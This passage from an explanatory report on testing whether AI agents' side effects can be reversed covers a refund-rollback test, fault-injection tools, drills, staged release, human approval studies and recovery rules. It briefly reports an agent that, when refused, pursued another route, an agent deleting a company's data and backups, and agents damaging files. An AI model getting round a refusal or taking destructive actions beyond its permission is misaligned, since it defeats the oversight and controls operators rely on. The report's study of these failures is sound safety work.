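Some legitimate changes are harder to preserve. Suppose a colleague sees that the order is marked as refunded and cancels its delivery. An undo that charges the customer again and restores the status leaves a paid order that nobody will send. The right response is to stop and ask a person, so the tester should include a case in which completing the rollback counts as a failure. The same problem can arise between agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes that compensating for one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that have acted in the meantime.

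An employee and the undo program can also try to fix the same mistake. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* says that a business can cancel a card refund only for a very short time, and only by hand on Stripe's website. After that, it has to charge the customer again. If an employee cancels the refund while the undo program is charging the card, the customer loses 40 dollars. The program should therefore check the refund's status before charging, and the shop should use one procedure to decide which remedy applies.

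### The completed refund test

The table below gives the results of one uninterrupted run. The figures and verdicts are illustrative.

| Effect | How the tester observed it | How the shop reversed it | What remained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer of order 7731 received 40 dollars | Looked up the refund by its reference number; the balance had risen from 0 to +40 | Charged the test card 40 dollars, which brought the balance back to 0 | Two transactions, and a second processing fee for the shop | Pass (the shop had accepted both in advance) |
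| Order 7731 changed from "paid" to "refunded" | Read the order in the shop's test database | Wrote back the status and nothing else | A note in the order's history; the customer's new address was still there | Pass |
| A workflow returned an item to stock | The count had risen from 12 to 13 | No step reversed it | A count of 13 with 12 items on the shelf | Fail |
| The customer of order 7713 received an email saying "we have refunded you" | Found it in a mailbox that the shop owns | Refunded order 7713, which made the email true | An email that was wrong for six minutes | Pass (accepted in advance) |
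| The payment service emailed the customer of order 7731 about the refund | Could not observe it, because the test account doesn't email customers by default | Unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive |

The run fails overall because of the stock count. The shop can add a step that corrects the count, then repeat all the runs, since the new step could fail or run twice. Repeating the runs won't resolve the issue in the last row. The simplest solution to that is to switch off the payment service's refund emails in the live account, so that the shop controls when the customer hears about the refund.

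### Tools that cause faults on purpose

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare or too dependent on timing for a tester to wait for them. Several tools cause these faults deliberately, but the tools interfere at different places, and only some of those places are useful for testing a rollback.

AgentChaos, a tool released in 2026, alters the replies that an agent receives from its language model. According to AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, it offers 65 ready-made faults and requires no change to the agent's code. Six basic faults, such as a server error, an empty reply or a reply cut off partway, can affect either the model's text or its tool calls. Each can occur once, on every call, on a random 30% of calls, or on the first three calls. These options account for 48 of the 65 faults, and the other 17 combine basic faults or place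 them at particular steps.

One of the combined faults makes the arguments of a tool call ambiguous, to imitate an agent that confuses two records. The shop could use it to cause a mix-up like the one between orders 7713 and 7731, then see whether anybody notices and starts a rollback. But AgentChaos doesn't interrupt the payment service, so it can't show whether a refund is still handled correctly when a reply is lost, or whether the undo works. Its published results mostly cover programming, mathematics and exam questions, which involve no payments to reverse.

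*AgentCheck* alters the replies from tools, which is closer to what the shop needs, but its replays send no new writes to the service. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes MCP-Injector, which sits between an agent and its tools and can delay messages, drop them silently or fake errors. Its mix of faults is based on incidents from 1,774 public software projects. A tool placed there could test a lost acknowledgement if it let the real request through and discarded only the reply. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each fault in the same record as the rest of the run, which would give the tester the proof that Xu at first lacked.

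### Regular drills

An undo can stop working after somebody changes a password, a database or the agent itself. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises operators to rehearse rollback every quarter and aim to restore an agent within five minutes to a version they have marked as reliable, which may not be the most recent one. This advice covers the agent's instructions, permissions and other settings, so the shop could meet the five-minute target without reversing any mistaken refunds.

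AWS also recommends running fault experiments at least monthly and holding quarterly "game days", when staff deal with deliberate failures in a realistic environment. For emergencies when the agent is unavailable, AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* suggests that staff talk through the written instructions every quarter and carry them out in a non-production environment twice a year. It advises keeping the instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent's systems and making sure more than one or two people can follow them.

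If the shop's undo breaks at a random time between quarterly drills, it will stay broken for an average of six or seven weeks before the next drill, while the agent issues about 3,000 refunds. An automated test in the separate account could run every night and after every change. The quarterly drill would then cover the parts that need people, such as cancelling a refund by hand.

Rasa, which makes software for building conversational agents, publishes a six-step drill that combines both kinds of rollback. Staff save the current version, start the new one in isolation, cause a failure, stop new traffic, and check that the old version or a human can take over. Then they look for partial or duplicate work in the systems that received the agent's requests. Rasa advises measuring the recovery time during the drill instead of assuming the team will meet its target. It also recommends naming someone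 to sort out any action that took effect just before the rollback.

### What a separate account leaves open

A separate account has no real customers and usually gets much less traffic than the live one. The tester can send many requests at once, but that only partly imitates a busy day on the live account.

Test and live accounts also differ in some of their timing. Payment services send automatic notices to a business's computers when something changes, and try again if a notice doesn't get through. Paddle makes three attempts over about two minutes in test accounts and up to 60 over about two days in live ones. In live use, a delayed notice of the mistaken refund could arrive the day after the rollback and cause the shop's software to again mark the order as refunded. The test account won't produce this fault by itself, so the tester should save a notice and deliver it late.

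Like any test copy, a separate account can't show how often real banks decline a charge or real customers dispute one. When a customer disputes a charge, Stripe takes back the payment and adds a fee. According to its testing guide, the business doesn't get the fee back even if it wins the dispute. If the shop's staff have ever refunded the wrong person and tried to recover the money, the records of those attempts may be better evidence, because they show how real banks and customers responded.

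### A small trial with real money

A trial in production is defensible when the remaining question can't be answered in a separate account and the shop could afford for every reversal in the trial to fail. I.e., it should come after the separate account has produced passes on everything it can test, and it should meet a few further conditions:

- The people who receive the effects have agreed to take part.
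- A control outside the agent limits the number and size of the payments.
- Somebody watches the whole trial, and a stop drill has shown that they can halt it.
- The trial includes no irreversible action that would do harm if it went wrong.

For example, 20 employees could each buy something for 40 dollars with their own card. The shop refunds them all to simulate a mistake and then tries to charge them again, so it has at most 800 dollars at risk. It should wait until the purchases have settled before issuing the refunds, because Stripe processes some early refunds as reversals, which remove the original charge from the customer's statement instead of adding a credit. A refund issued a minute after the purchase might therefore test something different from a refund issued after a complaint two weeks later.

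If all 20 charges succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the same calculation as for clean dry runs. The employees also know about the trial, so they won't dispute a charge that might surprise an ordinary customer. Refunding and recharging customers who haven't agreed to it would show whether they dispute such charges, but it would be hard to justify as a test.

The next stage is to let the agent handle a few real complaints. AWS suggests starting a new version on 5% to 10% of traffic, while Rasa says that no percentage is safe for everyone and that the choice depends on how much work the support staff can absorb. For the shop, 5% to 10% would be 100 to 200 refunds a month. A percentage doesn't limit the size of each refund, so a cap of, say, ten refunds a day and 50 dollars each would protect the shop better. The shop could then lose at most 500 dollars a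 day on refunds.

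## When unverified side effects should stop a deployment

The shop couldn't verify one side effect because its test account didn't show whether the payment service emails customers about refunds. A side effect is unverified until someone has checked, in the target system, both what it does and whether the operator can reverse or contain it. The shop must now decide whether this gap should delay the release.

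The argument for stopping has four premises:

1. An operator who releases an agent relies on being able to contain or reverse its errors.
2. On this deployment route, nobody has observed that ability.
3. The loss from an error may be permanent, and an agent can repeat the error at machine speed.
4. Waiting usually costs less than such a loss, and the operator can end the wait at any time.

The operator should therefore stop the route until somebody has verified the side effect, removed it or explicitly accepted the risk. (A deployment route is one combination of agent version, tool, credentials, target system and kind of action that the operator releases together.)

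### How well the premises hold

Operators need rollback because errors aren't always caught in time, and agents seldom catch their own. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But some errors don't matter enough to reverse, so an operator can release an agent without rollback if it writes only to a scratch file.

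An untested undo program may work perfectly, but an operator's confidence in an untested safeguard is poor evidence that it works, as Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations showed.

An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes one about every nine seconds, which is dangerous because people may not catch an error in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures between people and agents. In 152 of its 695 coded cases, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In some incidents, agents finished consequential actions before anyone could reasonably have reacted.

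Permanent losses are rarer. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a language model classified 998,481 tool calls by the company's business customers and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. The model couldn't see what the customers' own systems did afterwards, so the true share may differ. The figure also doesn't mean that anyone had tested how to reverse the other 99.2%.

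Waiting is only partly reversible. An operator can release the agent tomorrow but can't recover the sales lost today. Whether waiting costs less than releasing therefore depends on the size of the likely losses in each case.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a retailer's agent would issue 10,000 refunds a day. The retailer has had 300 clean dry runs, so it knows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. A wrong refund costs $40 if the retailer can't recover the money. Each recovery attempt costs $2 in fees and staff time, whether or not it works. Before counting these failures, the agent would gain the retailer $1,000 a day over its existing process.

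Let *p* be the agent's failure rate and *f* the probability that a reversal fails. The expected loss per day is

10,000 × *p* × (2 + 40*f*).

| True failure rate | Wrong refunds a day | Daily loss if reversal works | Daily loss if it never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $200 | $4,200 |
| 0.24% | 24 | $48 | $1,008 |
| 0.1% | 10 | $20 | $420 |

At a failure rate of 1%, the retailer makes 800 dollars a day if the reversal works and loses 3,200 if it doesn't. Suppose a live rollback test would take three days. Waiting for it would cost the retailer 2,400 dollars if the reversal works and save 9,600 if it doesn't, even if the retailer would have discovered the fault after three days of live use. The wait is worthwhile if the chance of a faulty reversal is above 20%, which seems a fairly low threshold for a reversal that nobody has ever tried.

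At a failure rate of 0.1%, the agent is profitable even if no reversal ever works, so stopping for the test would only lose money. The retailer doesn't know which of these rates is true, since 300 clean runs are consistent with both. It could do more dry runs instead of testing the rollback. About 1,260 clean runs would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.24%, where the agent roughly breaks even without any reversal.

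Relying on dry runs without reversal becomes impractical when each error costs more. If a wrong refund costs 4,000 dollars, the break-even failure rate without reversal is about one in 40,000, and establishing that rate would take roughly 120,000 clean dry runs. Testing the reversal would also take a lot of work, because if the agent failed 1% of the time, the retailer could tolerate only one failed reversal in 500 attempts. It would do better to leave refunds of that size to its staff.

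The calculation also treats failures as separate events. A bad update could make every refund wrong on the same day, which would cost 420,000 dollars if no reversal worked. A daily cap on the total refunded would limit that loss, whatever the average failure rate.

### Stopping a route instead of the agent

In the shop's test, the rollback failed to correct the stock count after the agent marked an order as refunded. The shop should stop the agent from marking orders as refunded until the rollback is fixed. The agent can still read complaints, look up orders, draft replies and prepare refunds for an employee to issue. Stopping the whole agent would give up this work without protecting the stock count any further.

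*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes several ways to intervene without shutting an agent down. A control outside the agent can pause an action, narrow the agent's permissions, modify a request, defer it until a condition is met, or escalate it to a person. For example, the shop could narrow the agent's permissions so it can read an order's status but not change it.

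The stop has to be enforced through permissions because an agent that is refused may look for another way. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several of an agent's requests and then saw it continue with a different approach. If the shop blocks the status tool but leaves the agent with a password for the order database, the agent can still change an order's status there.

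If every route shares an unverified part, such as the network boundary or the stop button, they should all stop together, as when Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations.

### A decision for each case

| What the operator knows | Example from the shop | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Verified reversible | A status change, once its undo passes the test | Release the route, and repeat the test after any relevant change |
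| Verified compensable | A refund that the shop has shown it can charge back | Release it with caps on number and size, and send failed compensations to a person |
| Known irreversible | An email to a customer | Release it only with approval and limits |
| Unknown | An email that the payment service may or may not send | Stop the route until somebody verifies the effect, removes it or accepts a stated maximum loss |

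If a test is inconclusive, the side effect stays in the last row. A failed test is more useful to the operator, who can then repair the undo or treat the effect as irreversible.

An action that nobody can undo can still be allowed if its effects are known, because an approver can judge the risk. Before approving an email, for example, they can read it, check the recipient and consider what would happen if it were wrong. An action with unknown effects should be stopped, even if it might be perfectly reversible, because the approver can't tell what loss they are accepting.

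An operator can still accept some unknowns by assuming the worst. If the shop doesn't know whether it can recover a refund, it can assume it can't, cap refunds at 500 dollars a day, and decide whether that maximum daily loss is acceptable. But this works only if the shop knows what the action does, because it can't put a limit on the damage from a workflow that changes records the shop hasn't identified.

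### Incomplete tests, delay and staged release

No test covers every failure, but a test only has to be good enough to change the deployment decision. In the 40-dollar example, the retailer could tolerate reversals that fail up to 20% of the time. Fourteen independent reversals without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 19%. That would be enough to release the agent, though it would not prove that the rollback always works.

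Delaying a deployment can also do a lot of harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let an automated check approve their coding agent's actions shipped about 25% more code changes. These customers chose the setting themselves and may have been more productive anyway, and more changes don't always add more value. Still, stopping every agent until every side effect had been tested would probably do more harm than it prevented. Stopping one route is less disruptive, and stopping at all is a poor choice when the possible loss is small.

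Many operators limit the harm by releasing an agent in stages. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* recommends a staged release with an automatic return to the previous version if quality falls below a threshold. If the retailer started by giving the agent 5% of its refunds, the agent would issue 500 a day. At a failure rate of 1%, the retailer would lose at most about 210 dollars a day, which may be a reasonable price for finding out how the agent performs.

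A staged release is therefore a good answer when each error is small and somebody will notice it. It works less well in other cases:

- Returning to the previous version doesn't recover any mistaken refunds.
- The automatic return depends on a measurement that detects the problem, and a refund to the wrong order may look like a success.
- A single action can do all the damage, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's data and backups.

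### Whether human approval is enough

If a person approved every action, the operator might not need to verify whether the actions could be reversed. Several recent studies measured how well people decide which actions to approve, and their results vary widely.

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic, which had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an ordinary user. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading requests after many harmless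 ones.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its instructions. Those who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, but 12 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. Another group set rules in advance, but 114 of their 140 rules told the assistant to ask for approval when the action came up. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because they said yes when it asked.

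People approve fewer improper requests when they have better information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 people a mix of proper requests and requests that broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, which briefly described the next action, people approved 55.0% of the improper requests. When they also saw the exact details, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. Adding a plain statement of the combined effect reduced this to 24.2%, although the last improvement could be due to chance.

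If the retailer's staff used the study's best design and performed as well as the participants, 24 of the 100 wrong refunds a day would get through, which is about the break-even point without any reversal. But checking 10,000 refunds a day would take about 92 hours of work at the study's median of 33 seconds per decision, and the staff would refuse about 1,400 proper refunds. In practice, they would probably miss more errors than the participants did, because only one in a hundred of the retailer's refunds is improper, compared with half of the requests in the study.

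Human approval is much more practical when few actions need it. If 0.8% of 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, one person could review all 80 in about 45 minutes.

Reviewers' confidence doesn't reveal which errors they have missed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it and rated their confidence, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure made them more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a clearer display of an agent's work on 12 people. The participants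 found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they became more confident when they missed an error.

Users also need to know what an action will do and whether it can be undone before they approve it, and they lack this information when its side effects are unverified. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can recover from the action. This is sensible, but someone has to test the recovery before a request can show whether it works.

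Approval and rollback work best together because approval reduces the number of errors and a tested rollback reduces the damage from those that get through. Anthropic now lets its automated check approve most actions by default, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Actions that can't wait

Some actions are urgent enough that delaying deployment causes a greater loss than deploying with an untested rollback. Suppose a bank has an agent that blocks stolen cards, and nobody has tested whether its unblocking program works. Every hour without the agent could let thieves take money that the bank won't recover. A wrongly blocked card is a nuisance, but an employee can unblock it by hand.

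In this case, waiting isn't less harmful than deploying, so the argument doesn't require the bank to stop. The bank could release the agent with a limit on how many cards it may block in an hour, and have a named manager accept the remaining risk. It should still test the unblocking program as soon as possible, because if the agent blocks 5,000 cards by mistake, the staff won't be able to unblock them quickly by hand.

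An operator can make most of these decisions before an emergency. "Urgent" should refer to a specific list of actions, since an agent or a busy employee could otherwise call almost anything urgent.

### What official rules require

The US standards agency NIST publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for federal computer systems. The catalogue requires organisations to test their contingency plans, which cover keeping a system running or restoring it after a failure, but lets them choose how often to test and which tests to use. Checklists and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure, count as tests, so an organisation could comply without restoring anything.

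The catalogue also has a stronger version that includes a full recovery of the system to a known state. According to Open Security Architecture's listing, this version isn't in any of NIST's baselines, the minimum safeguards for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but a separate requirement for systems that process transactions is in the moderate and high baselines. That requirement calls for the ability to recover transactions, which is closer to what the shop needs, but it doesn't call for a test of whether a customer's bank will return a mistaken refund.

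Two other parts of NIST's catalogue resemble the argument for stopping. One requires a senior official to authorise a system before it begins operating and to explicitly accept the risk, including the risk to other organisations. A named person is then responsible for accepting the risk, unlike when a team informally decides to go ahead. The other requires an organisation to ensure that data stops passing through a connected system to other systems when it can't verify the controls on those other systems. This requirement concerns the exchange of information, though, not whether anyone can reverse an action.

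The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must test their response and recovery plans at least once a year, and also when they make substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. Giving an agent the power to make payments would probably count as such a change for a bank. Firms must also periodically test their procedures for restoring data from backups.

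Both sets of rules are broad enough to cover an agent as part of a larger computer system, but neither has specific requirements for reversing an agent's side effects. An operator could therefore meet the existing recovery-testing requirements by restoring its own servers, without trying to reverse a payment its agent had made. NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI, but in October 2026 its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents among its proposed use cases.
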